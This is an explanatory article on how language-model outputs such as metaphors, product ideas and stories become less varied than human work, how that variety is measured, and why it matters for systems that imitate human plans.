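# Homogenization of language-model ideas and creative writing compared with human work

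## Narrow output and why it matters for imitating people

In research on language models, homogenization means a fall in the variety of a set of outputs, regardless of the quality of each one. Stories, product ideas and plans from language models, or from people working with them, often resemble one another more than a comparable set from people working alone. Researchers disagree about how large the effect is and what causes it. It matters to anyone who writes or brainstorms with these systems. It also matters for AI designs in which a system imitates the plans people would make and then picks one of the better ones, because a narrow imitation may leave out some human plans.

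For example, in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. The largest group of answers compared time to a river. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river.

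None of those answers is a mistake on its own. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus. Neither team has a matched human baseline, meaning human answers to the same prompt, of the same length and format, scored with the same measure. So the 80.5% shows that the models concentrate on one idea, but we don't know whether people would concentrate on it any less.

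### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A separate routine, the decoder, selects one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In sampling, the decoder draws the token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Sampling is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers.

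Temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support system has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

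| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A high temperature makes unlikely actions more probable but never changes the ranking, so looking up the order remains the most likely action at any setting. Many systems also cut off the tail, the many options that each appear rarely. In top-p sampling, a common method, the decoder keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold p, and drops the rest. A rare option can therefore stay excluded even when the temperature is raised. With p at 0.9, the value in both metaphor experiments, the decoder in the toy case would never deny a request at temperature 1 or even at temperature 2, where the other three actions still have a combined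 probability of 92%.

In an agent, a system that uses a model to plan, call software tools and act on the results, a single sampled token can shape the rest of the run, for example by deciding whether the system looks up an order or escalates the case. The probability of a whole answer, story or plan is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The full distribution is too large to write out (twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 already allow about 10⁹⁴ sequences), so researchers sample the same prompt many times and examine the outputs. They have to examine the ideas as well as the wording, because a model may phrase a metaphor differently each time but almost always choose a river.

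Training determines what the probabilities represent. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is a pretrained model, often called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, liken it to an author who must model the psychology of the characters, because continuing a forum argument accurately requires capturing the participants' goals and writing styles. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, describe a common sequence in which the model is trained first on example instructions and answers, then on ranked answers, and finally with rewards for outputs that pass a correctness check.

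Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching the frequencies in human writing. If one writer in fifty compares time to a pickpocket, a perfect predictor makes that comparison one time in fifty. Training on preferences favours the answers people like better and doesn't require the model to keep that frequency, so it can reduce variety. A pretrained model therefore seems better suited to imitating people, where the goal is to reproduce the distribution of what they would write or do.

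It is not automatically a varied one, though. Fortier and colleagues had the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, complete a bare sentence about time, and the comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, 87% of the completions compared time to a river, even though the model's parameters had not changed.

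### Quality, novelty and variety

Arguments about whether AI improves creative work often fail to separate quality, novelty and variety, even though one can increase while another decreases. Quality and novelty are properties of a single item, and novelty is how much the item differs from what already exists. Variety is how much the items in a set differ from one another. A tool can make each item more novel while making the whole collection less varied. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, attribute much of the disagreement in the field to treating novelty and variety as one thing.

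*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) discusses three product ideas for college students: an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop riser, and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. The book holder and laptop riser are similar because both are stands that make reading more comfortable, while the strap solves a different problem. If a set consisted of ten stands, for items such as books, laptops, tablets and sheet music, students rating them one at a time might want to buy every one. The set would still contain roughly one idea, but the ratings would not reveal this because each stand could be a good product on its own.

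A set of ideas can also be narrow when each idea is novel. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked for hypotheses about why the stars might be disappearing one by one from the night sky. The human answers included an artist erasing an illusion, a massive cloud drifting across the view, and aliens draining the stars of energy. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, suggested an invisible sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of dark-matter organisms that feeds on starlight, and a living wave of dark matter that cocoons each star. The cloud is probably the least original of the six, and any of the model's answers would stand out among others like it. But the model's answers all involve dark matter, so they are much less varied as a set than the three human answers.

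Those six are selected examples from the paper, but the pattern also holds across four tasks of this kind and four short-story tasks, with 50 answers per task from each source. Human raters scored the model's unedited output higher on average for a mix of usability and creativity, but it was less varied than the human sets.

### Three forms of narrowing

Within-model repetition occurs when one model gives similar answers to repeated samples of the same prompt. Cross-model convergence occurs when different models give similar answers to the same prompt. (Jiang and colleagues call these "intra-model repetition" and "inter-model homogeneity".) Convergence across users occurs when different people produce more similar work because they used a model. In practice, these three phenomena don't always occur together, though people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

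A model can keep producing the same idea even when other models produce a different one. With the "happy to help" opening, the pretrained Llama model mostly wrote about the river, but Fortier and colleagues found that two other pretrained models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, wrote about a thief in 85% and 76% of completions, respectively. Using Llama alone would therefore give little besides rivers. Pooling Llama with OLMo would give both ideas, but pooling OLMo with Qwen would give mostly thieves.

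Conversely, two models could each spread their answers evenly over the same twenty metaphors. Neither would be repetitive, but pooling their answers would add no variety. A change that reduces repetition within a model may also do little to reduce similarity between models. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the metaphor prompt to address a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of spread rose by 66% within single models but only 26% between them.

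Convergence across users also depends on how people use the model. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which each participant's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a tool that used no AI. The ideas pooled across participants were less varied, however, which no participant could have noticed from their own list. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who drafted an answer for the model to finish, or who finished a draft from the model, produced more varied answers as a group than they would have by copying the model outright, but less varied answers than people working alone.

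The effect on variety also depends on how many people use the model. A few users in a large crowd could even increase the crowd's variety, if the model suggests ideas that the others would rarely have. Variety falls later, as the users begin to outnumber everyone else and resemble each other. Groups can also converge without a model. Youngblood and colleagues point to the game of Go, where the variety of opening moves peaked in the early 1980s and then declined as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones, well before any program could beat the best humans. A fall in variety among people who use AI is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it, unless there is a comparison group.

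### When variety is wanted

Many questions, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest, should get the same answer every time. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types by what would make two answers usefully different. A request to name any Spanish-speaking country has several correct answers, and a simulated die roll should be random. Answers about the number of divisors of 196 should agree on the number but can use different methods. For a riddle, a story or advice about a Mother's Day gift, people generally want answers that differ in substance.

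Some requests need both consistency and variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of managing severe chronic pain, where the facts about drug interactions and safe doses should stay fixed but the range of treatments offered should be wide. Plans usually need both too. Ten proposals for the same project should agree on the budget and the deadline but differ on what to do.

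Variety is useful in a search because the searcher keeps only the best result. According to Terwiesch and colleagues, the quality of the best idea in a batch depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average, and how widely their quality varies. Nobody has to build the bad ideas, so a source that produces more very good and very bad ones can be worth having. But a narrow source with a high enough average can still produce the best single idea, and a batch can be full of different ideas that are all equally mediocre.

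A model that imitates people should vary its answers as much as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues note that people asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a ..." will often give the same word. A faithful imitator should too, and a model that supplied fifty different animals would be a worse imitation, however inventive the list. Narrow output is a concern when the model keeps to a few plans where people would choose many different ones.

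An agent can choose a plan by drawing a hundred from an imitator of people, scoring them, and carrying out one of the best. A quantilizer, which LessWrong describes as selecting reasonably effective actions from a distribution of human-like ones, is one such design. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that taking the best of N samples fails to return an optimal answer only when none of the samples is optimal. If the best plan has probability p in each draw, N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If people would propose that plan one time in a hundred, an imitator that matched them would miss it in 37% of batches of a hundred. An imitator that proposed it one time in ten thousand would miss it in 99% of them, and a better scoring method would not help. Drawing more plans would help, unless the imitator gave the best plan zero probability.

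## How the variety of a set of texts or ideas is measured

Every measure of variety needs a rule for when two texts count as different. The easiest rule to apply compares their words, and the most direct one relies on a person to judge whether they express the same idea. These rules often give different results, so a claim that a model's output is "less varied" depends on which rule was used.

Measured variety also depends on which texts go into the set. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) took one output for each of thousands of prompts, which shows whether a model reuses the same vocabulary and sentence structures across prompts. A model could do well on that test and still propose the same plan every time it is asked for one. Testing a model meant to imitate people therefore requires many answers to the same prompt.

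### Shared words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The most common word-based score is the share of n-grams that are different:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

If each of ten sentences is made of ten different words, the set scores 0.1 for single words when the sentences are identical and 1 when they have no words in common.

One score in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) divides the number of distinct n-word sequences by the total number of n-word sequences, then adds up this ratio for n from 1 to 4, so the maximum is 4. Another measures how much the file compressor gzip shrinks the texts, since repetitive text shrinks more. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers in pairs, dividing the number of four-character sequences found in both by the number found in either. This also works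 for languages that don't put spaces between words.

The ratio falls as texts get longer, because a long text keeps reusing words such as "the" and "of". In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64 out of 4, while their reference summaries, averaging 52 words, scored 3.16, even though journalists wrote both. Cutting every text to the same length is a crude fix. Guo and colleagues instead draw the same number of n-grams from every set.

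A bigger problem is that people can express the same idea in different words. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives the example of someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies "It was pretty dull" and "Not anything that important" share no words, but both mean that nothing much happened.

To test the measures, Tevet and Berant had people write five answers to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, then pick one answer and rephrase it five times. A good measure should tell the two kinds of set apart. The table shows how accurately each measure did so with the best possible cut-off; guessing would score 50%. Sentence-BERT is an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors. The human raters scored each set as a whole.

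| Task | Distinct-n | Sentence-BERT | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a short story | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| Replying to a Reddit comment | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| Completing a three-word prompt | 68% | 81% | 89% |

Word-based measures of variety classify sets better than chance, because people with different ideas tend to use different words, but they misclassified about a third of the sets in two of the three tasks. In tests by Guo and colleagues, word-based and embedding-based scores had a correlation of −0.14, so a varied vocabulary is weak evidence of varied content.

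### Embedding similarity

Most studies of homogenization use embeddings. The vector for a text is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For n answers with vectors z₁ to zₙ, the mean pairwise similarity is

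S = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Fifty answers from one model make 1,225 pairs. To compare two models, researchers average over the 2,500 pairs with one answer from each. Some studies instead measure how close each answer is to the average of all the others.

This score depends on much more than the ideas in the texts. Liu and Shu (2026) point out in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that when every vector has length 1, S is almost exactly the squared length of the average vector. Anything the texts share, including language, topic and tone, makes that average vector longer and so raises S. The score for unrelated texts also varies with the embedding model. Random pairs of Reddit comments had a mean cosine of 0.92 with DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences, but 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with mpnet, which were. A score of 0.5 could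 therefore indicate close agreement or none, depending on the model.

Text length can also have a large effect on measured similarity. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 long comments to its first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. As the excerpts grew from 10 to 150 words, their mean similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, even though they came from the same comments. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

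Liu's earlier study of two political forums had reported that conservative commenters became more alike after late 2022 while liberals changed much less, but changes in comment length could explain most of that difference. The conservatives' average comment shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of topic or author, the scrambled data still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. On two technical question-and-answer sites, people wrote longer answers after ChatGPT appeared, and the earlier study's method wrongly counted this as homogenization.

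The problem is worst for studies that follow a website over time. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies and found no serious risk in the 14 that compared groups at a single point in time using either a sentence-trained model or a commercial embedding service. They also re-analysed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some people wrote short stories after seeing an idea from a model. Those stories remained more alike than the unaided ones under all three embedding models, but a standard correction, which subtracts the average vector and rescales what is left, reversed the result. Comparing texts only with others of similar length is safer.

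Style also distorts embedding measures, making models look less varied compared with people. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.37 between two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, because the wording differed. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. In their data, the gap between people and the model was two to three times as large with embeddings as with a measure that sorted ideas into categories.

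In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) ran an experiment that separates style from ideas. One group of writers came up with their own metaphors and had a model polish only the explanations. Their metaphors alone were about as varied as those of people working without AI. When the researchers embedded the metaphors and explanations together, the group's work looked clearly less varied.

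The prompt also affects similarity scores, because two answers to the same prompt are normally in the same language, on the same topic and in a similar format. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, and of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. They therefore dispute the use of 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Models wrote all of these answers, so some of the similarity may come from a style that models share.

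Embeddings may be too imprecise to compare plans. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four embedding models on solutions to maths problems, and none reliably detected a different method beyond coarse surface differences. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses several measures chosen in advance. This prevents researchers from picking the one that gives the result they want, but it doesn't help if every measure is sensitive to style.

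### Asking a reader

People were the best judges of variety in Tevet and Berant's test, but pilot raters struggled with sets of more than ten answers and gave varied sets lower scores if the answers were bad. Stories are even harder to judge because a story contains many ideas and readers may disagree about which one matters.

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, use an easier question. A judge reads a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and picks the candidate whose narrative is closer to the reference. For a reference source i and a candidate source j, where a source is either a particular model or people, the selection rate is

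Mᵢⱼ = (times the judge picks j's story) / (times j's story is a candidate for a reference by i)

If models repeat themselves, judges should consistently match a model's story with another by the same model. Two annotators agreed on 86% of 100 such choices. They agreed on only about three-quarters of choices when the candidate stories came from two different models and the reference story came from a third source.

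A selection rate depends on the other stories in the pool. An automated judge matched a human story to a human reference in 7% of its comparisons when the rivals came from large commercial models, and in 50% when they came from versions of one small open model. The rate was higher because the small model's stories were poorer matches for the human references, not because people's stories had become more alike. An automated judge such as GPT-5 costs much less than human readers and agreed with them about 81% of the time, but Schaeffer and colleagues warn that language models tend to prefer text like their own.

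### Sorting answers into ideas

Another approach is to sort the answers into groups that express the same idea and count the groups. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They trained a classifier to make this judgment, using human labels for 1,100 pairs of answers. Given one pair that people consider equivalent and one that they don't, the classifier would rate the first as more likely to be equivalent about 81% of the time. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses the benchmark, reports the benchmark's score as distinctₖ, the number of groups among k answers.

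Deng and colleagues sort fitness products along three dimensions: the kind of exercise, the psychological need and the form of the product. With 9, 9 and 10 categories, there are 810 possible combinations. Under this scheme, the smart kettlebell and the jump rope count as different if one falls under strength and the other under cardio. But the count depends on the categories someone chooses. A laptop riser and an adjustable book holder could be two products or two examples of a stand, and coarser categories tend to give a lower count.

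A plain count treats an idea that appears once the same as one that appears 80 times. The effective number of ideas takes the frequencies into account. If idea i makes up a share pᵢ of the answers, then

effective number = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective number of ideas is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly. Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. The format of the answers can distort this number. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 6.23 for their 750 time metaphors, but 132 of the answers offered several metaphors. Among the answers that gave just one, the effective number was only 1.86.

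The Vendi Score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) doesn't require sorting answers into ideas. It takes a table K of the similarities between all n answers, with 1 for each answer compared with itself, and computes the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n. These add up to 1, so they can replace the shares in the formula above. The Vendi Score equals the result of the original formula when similarities are 1 within an idea and 0 between ideas, but not when they come from embeddings. For example, two different ideas with a cosine similarity of 0.7 give eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, and a Vendi Score of about 1.5 instead of 2. The score therefore has the same problems as the similarity measure it uses.

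### Rare ideas and unseen ones

Suppose that in 100 answers one idea appears 80 times and 20 other ideas appear once each. The entropy is about 1.10, so the effective number of ideas is 3.0. A set in which three ideas appear about 33 times each has the same effective number, but it has no rare ideas for someone looking for unusual plans.

| | One idea 80 times, 20 ideas once each | Three ideas, about 33 times each |
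|---|---|---|
| Different ideas seen | 21 | 3 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The same with more weight on common ideas | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance that the next answer is new | 20% | 0% |

The first three rows are all Hill numbers, given by (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)). *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends them to account for similarity between items. Setting q to 0 counts the ideas, letting q approach 1 gives the effective number, and setting q to 2 gives the third row. If the values fall steeply as q rises, the set has a long tail, which a single average can hide. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a mean cosine similarity of 0.8 could come from one dominant idea with a tail of others, or from mild rephrasings of one idea throughout.

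The last row estimates the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything that hasn't appeared in the sample. Ecologists have the same problem when they ask what a survey of species has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) traces to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing published in 1953, is

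missing mass ≈ (number of ideas seen exactly once) / (number of answers)

This works because any one of the 100 answers could have arrived last. The last answer would have been new only if its idea appeared nowhere else in the set, which is true of 20 answers. The chance that the last answer was new is therefore about 20%, and the chance for the next answer should be about the same. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the principle as using what has been seen to learn about what has not. The 20% applies to the next answer, and the chance falls as more of the rare ideas appear.

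A hundred answers is a small sample for this purpose. If one answer in five really came from a very long tail, repeated batches of 100 would mostly give estimates between 12% and 28%. The estimate can also be zero when the tail isn't empty, since a tail with a total probability of 3% would be absent from about one batch in twenty. If the classifier that sorts the answers treats each garbled or reworded one as a new idea, the estimate will indicate a supply of new ideas that doesn't exist.

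Good–Turing also can't tell whether the unseen ideas are ones that people would have. For that we need coverage, the share of the human range of ideas or plans that a model reaches in a given number of samples. If people have K different ideas, and the model produces idea i with probability mᵢ in each draw, the expected coverage after N independent draws is

coverage(N) = (1/K) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − mᵢ)ᴺ]

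Suppose people's true frequencies match the first set, with one idea at 80% and 20 ideas at 1% each. In 100 draws, a perfect imitator would produce about 65% of the 21 ideas. A model that gave the common idea 99% of the time and each rare one 0.05% of the time would produce only 9%, rising to 42% after 1,000 draws. Weighting each idea by how often people have it would raise this narrower model's coverage after 100 draws from 9% to 81%, because the common idea alone contributes 80 percentage points. The weighted figure suits someone who wants typical answers, but it is a poor guide when the best plan may be a rare one.

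### The human baseline

A similarity score means little without a matched human baseline. Using embeddings, Terwiesch and colleagues found that human ideas had a mean similarity of 0.254 in one data set and 0.382 in another. A model that scored 0.38 would therefore seem more repetitive than people in the first data set, but about the same as people in the second. When the measure is a count of different ideas, the human and model samples also need the same number of answers, because a larger sample usually contains more different ideas.

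D K and Hatzel matched human and model stories unusually carefully. They took human stories of 200 to 300 words from a Reddit writing forum and gave the models the same prompts. They paired human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the second author was unlikely to have copied the first. But they only used stories with at least 100 upvotes, so their baseline represents popular amateur stories, which may be more or less varied than ordinary ones.

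Finding people who answer without a model is also getting harder. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded the results of a small pilot with online workers because they suspected that most of the answers were machine-written. Deng and colleagues dropped participants who spent more than 10% of the session on other screens, which left 99 of 121. If some AI answers remain in the human sample, the human baseline will probably look less varied than it should, making the model look better.

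### One person or many people

Fifty samples from one model can be compared with one answer from each of fifty people, or with fifty answers from one person. The right choice depends on whether the model is supposed to imitate a group of people or one person. The second comparison has a single source on both sides, while in the first the human answers also vary because fifty people have had different experiences.

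Let pₖ(x) be the probability that person k proposes idea x, and let wₖ be that person's weight in the population. The population's distribution is then the mixture

p(x) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x)

The entropy of the mixture of individuals' answer distributions is never lower than the average entropy of the individuals. If ten people each have one fixed answer, and all ten answers differ, the effective number of answers is 1 for each person and 10 for the group. A model that always gave the same one of those answers would imitate one person perfectly but miss the group's other nine answers.

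Deng and colleagues collected data on both kinds of variety. They asked 99 people for ten fitness products each, one at a time, and ran 99 sessions of GPT-4o in which the model could also see its earlier ideas. Within a session, people and the model produced almost equally varied ideas. Each further idea added an average of 1.020 new categories for people and 1.023 for the model, out of a possible 3. But first ideas varied more across people than across model sessions. The first ideas of ten people covered an average of 9.0 different combinations of categories, compared with 6.0 for ten sessions. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, first ideas were even more alike.

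So one session covers about as wide a range of ideas as one person, but many sessions together cover a narrower range than many people. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) cites a study with a different result, in which one model asked ten times matched the collective creativity of eight to ten people. However, that study scored creativity rather than the range of ideas.

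If a model is meant to imitate one person, such as an agent that plans as a particular engineer would, its variety should be compared with one person's. The data for this comparison are hard to collect because people remember what they have just said and avoid repeating it. A list of ten ideas from one person therefore probably overstates how much their answers would vary if they were asked afresh each time. A model sampled afresh has no memory of its earlier answers. The closest match would be to ask the same person again after long gaps, or to let the model see its own list, as Deng and colleagues did.

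A model meant to imitate a population should be compared with many people who each answer once, and the choice of people affects the result. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, non-native English speakers produced a more varied pool of metaphors than native speakers, so a baseline of native speakers alone would have been easier for a model to match.

Dong and Yakura also tried to imitate their whole population by giving a model a persona for every participant, based on details such as age, education and first language. The best model recovered 75% of the variety of the people who worked without AI, as measured by embeddings. Deng and colleagues used 99 random personas and counted combinations of categories instead. They found 208, the same number their 99 people produced. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so their results don't directly conflict. An equal count doesn't show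 that the personas had the same ideas as the people, because two pools can each contain 208 combinations and share few of them.

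## Repeated plots, names and forms in stories and poems

Stories can share wording, plot elements or themes. Two stories that both open in "twilight's hush" share wording. If a policeman gives helpful directions in both, they share a plot element, even if no two sentences match. They can also share only a theme, such as grief. Models repeat both wording and plots heavily, though few studies compare them with people given the same task.

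### Repeated plot elements

In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up!*, a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the story without this ending and collected 100 continuations, none of which resembles Kafka's. The policeman says to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and a bakery serves as a landmark in 16.

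Few people would have thought of Kafka's ending either, and the researchers didn't ask 100 people to try. For a comparison with human writing, they turned the same idea into a score. They cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words, go back to each earlier point in the story, and have a model continue it 20 times from there. GPT-4 then checks whether each continuation contains a similar plot segment, ignoring names and specific objects. If a share pᵢⱼ of the continuations from point j contain something like segment i, the score of that segment is

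SGᵢ = −Σⱼ 0.9ʲ ln pᵢⱼ / Σⱼ 0.9ʲ

where the sums run over all the earlier points. The weights mean that a repetition lowers the score more when the model produces it early, with less of the story to go on.

The test covered 50 prompts from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum and 50 plot summaries of television episodes. Human stories scored clearly higher than those by GPT-4 or LLaMA-3, with a gap of more than 6 points over LLaMA-3. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for LLaMA-3's stories, the stories' scores rose by only 0.6 points on the television plots and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts. The two models therefore repeat many of the same plot elements.

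A gap of 6 points is hard to interpret because the scale has a jump in it. A segment that recurs in one of 20 continuations scores 3.0, while one that never recurs scores 13.8 in the paper's worked example, apparently because the calculation replaces zero with one in a million. The average therefore mostly reflects how many segments never recur.

The score is also one-sided, since a model writes all the continuations. A human story scores well if models rarely generate its plot, even if people constantly repeat one another's plots. The result is therefore good evidence that these models seldom generate the plots people write, which matters for imitation, but weak evidence that people's plots are more varied.

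### Comparing whole stories

D K and Hatzel avoid this problem by comparing finished stories with one another. For each of 44 prompts, they used two human stories and two from each of ten models. Four models were large (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were mid-sized open models, and three were successive post-training stages of OLMo 3 7B, a small open model.

Two people judged each of 100 triplets, choosing which of two candidate stories was closer to a reference story. They were told to consider themes, events and outcomes, and to ignore style, setting and names. The table leaves out triplets in which two different models wrote the candidates and neither wrote the reference.

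| Reference by | Candidates by | Triplets | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The same model and a person | 7 | The same model, 100% |
| A model | Another model and a person | 28 | The other model, 91% |
| A model | The same model and another model | 18 | The same model, 89% |
| A person | Another person and a model | 11 | The model, 73% |

The last row surprisingly suggests that a human story is usually closer to a model's story than to another person's, but it is based on only 11 triplets. The 73% is eight of them, and a fair coin would land heads at least eight times in 11 tosses about 11% of the time.

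D K and Hatzel then automated the comparison for 53,240 triplets. GPT-5 reduced each story to its theme, events and outcome, and an embedding model compared these summaries. If the source of a story made no difference, each candidate would win about half the time. When a model had written the reference and one candidate, that candidate won 80% to 90% of the time for most models. Kimi's figure was 73.9%, and the lowest was 62.6%, for the earliest OLMo stage. When people had written the reference and one candidate, that candidate won only 30.8% of the time. When a model had written the reference, a human candidate won 9.2% to 16.8% of the time, depending on the model.

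### The "mean narrative"

D K and Hatzel's explanation is that large models converge on a "mean" narrative, which is close to many individual human stories but lacks the differences between them. A geometric example shows how this could happen. Suppose the human stories for a prompt all lie at distance 1 from a central point, in unrelated directions. In a space with many dimensions, any two of them are then about 1.4 apart. The central story is only 1 away from each of them, so a model that always writes it will match any one person's story more closely than another person's story does. A model could therefore match human stories well when compared with them one at a time, while missing nearly all the variety among them.

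The human figure of 30.8% stays below 50%, and far below the figures for most models, even after allowing for the small sample. It comes from 880 comparisons that reuse just 44 pairs of human stories. Even if every comparison involving a given pair had come out the same way, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

The filters, which kept only short and popular human stories, are more of a worry. Reddit users may well reward an unexpected take on a prompt. If so, popular stories would be further from the obvious plot than ordinary ones, and further from one another. The word limit could have a similar effect by favouring stories built around one twist. The filters could also inflate the models' figures, since a model's story wins more easily when the human story it is compared with is eccentric. Only the third row of the table avoids this problem, because it involves no human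 stories. The bias could run the other way if voters like the same kind of story every time, but this can't be checked without unpopular stories. The study does show that these models' stories are less varied than popular amateur stories of this length.

The claim that models approach the mean as they get larger and receive more post-training has weaker support. When GPT-5 judged the stories directly with a human reference, it selected human stories 7% of the time against the large models, 22% against the mid-sized models and 50% against the OLMo stages. This fits the claim, but the groups also differ in who trained the models and on what data.

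### The order of events in Chinese web fiction

In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the order of events in a plot. They built on Vladimir Propp's 1928 argument that Russian folktales are made from 31 recurring units, such as a prohibition, a departure or a fight with the villain. They derived 34 such units from 100 popular Chinese web novels, including a hero losing their memory or suddenly being given an extraordinary power. They then had three models continue the same passage five times each.

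Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, produced almost the same plot in all five continuations. In three, the hero learns of a misfortune, gets some information, fights, meets a benefactor and gains a power. In the other two, memory loss replaces the fight. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 each produced five different sequences, although all of DeepSeek's led to a victory or a defeat. Ma and colleagues describe nearly all the stories as unfolding identically, which fits Doubao much better than the other models.

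There are no human continuations of the passage to compare with the models', and web fiction written by people is also formulaic. In the novels that Ma and colleagues sampled, each of six common kinds of scene followed a default pattern at least 60% of the time. They attribute the models' repetition to a failure to understand narrative units, because the best models correctly labelled only 36% of the units in a short test. But the low score doesn't establish that cause, since many novelists couldn't label Propp's units either.

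### Character names

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given objects in a fixed order. When the prompt gave no instructions about names, a model's most common name accounted on average for 21% of its named characters, and its five most common names for 46%. Two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, about the rate expected if the model used only 14 names, all equally often.

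Across the models, 18% of the named characters in English stories were called Elara. Jacob, the most popular name in the American register used for comparison, accounted for 0.7% of births. But naming a baby is a different task from naming a character, and human authors have their own stock names. A matched baseline would need human stories about the same five objects.

Forbidding a model's 20 most-used names partly shifted the repetition to other names. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, stopped using the name Tiber and used Hemlock instead, 44 times in roughly 200 stories. The models also used more invented names, and the share of English names that appear in the register fell from 52% to 20%.

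Another method worked much better. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names and proposed five sets of names, and a program favoured sets with names that had rarely come up before. One version cut the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.5%. But the average embedding similarity between stories fell by only 0.013, so a large gain in name variety is poor evidence that the stories themselves are more varied.

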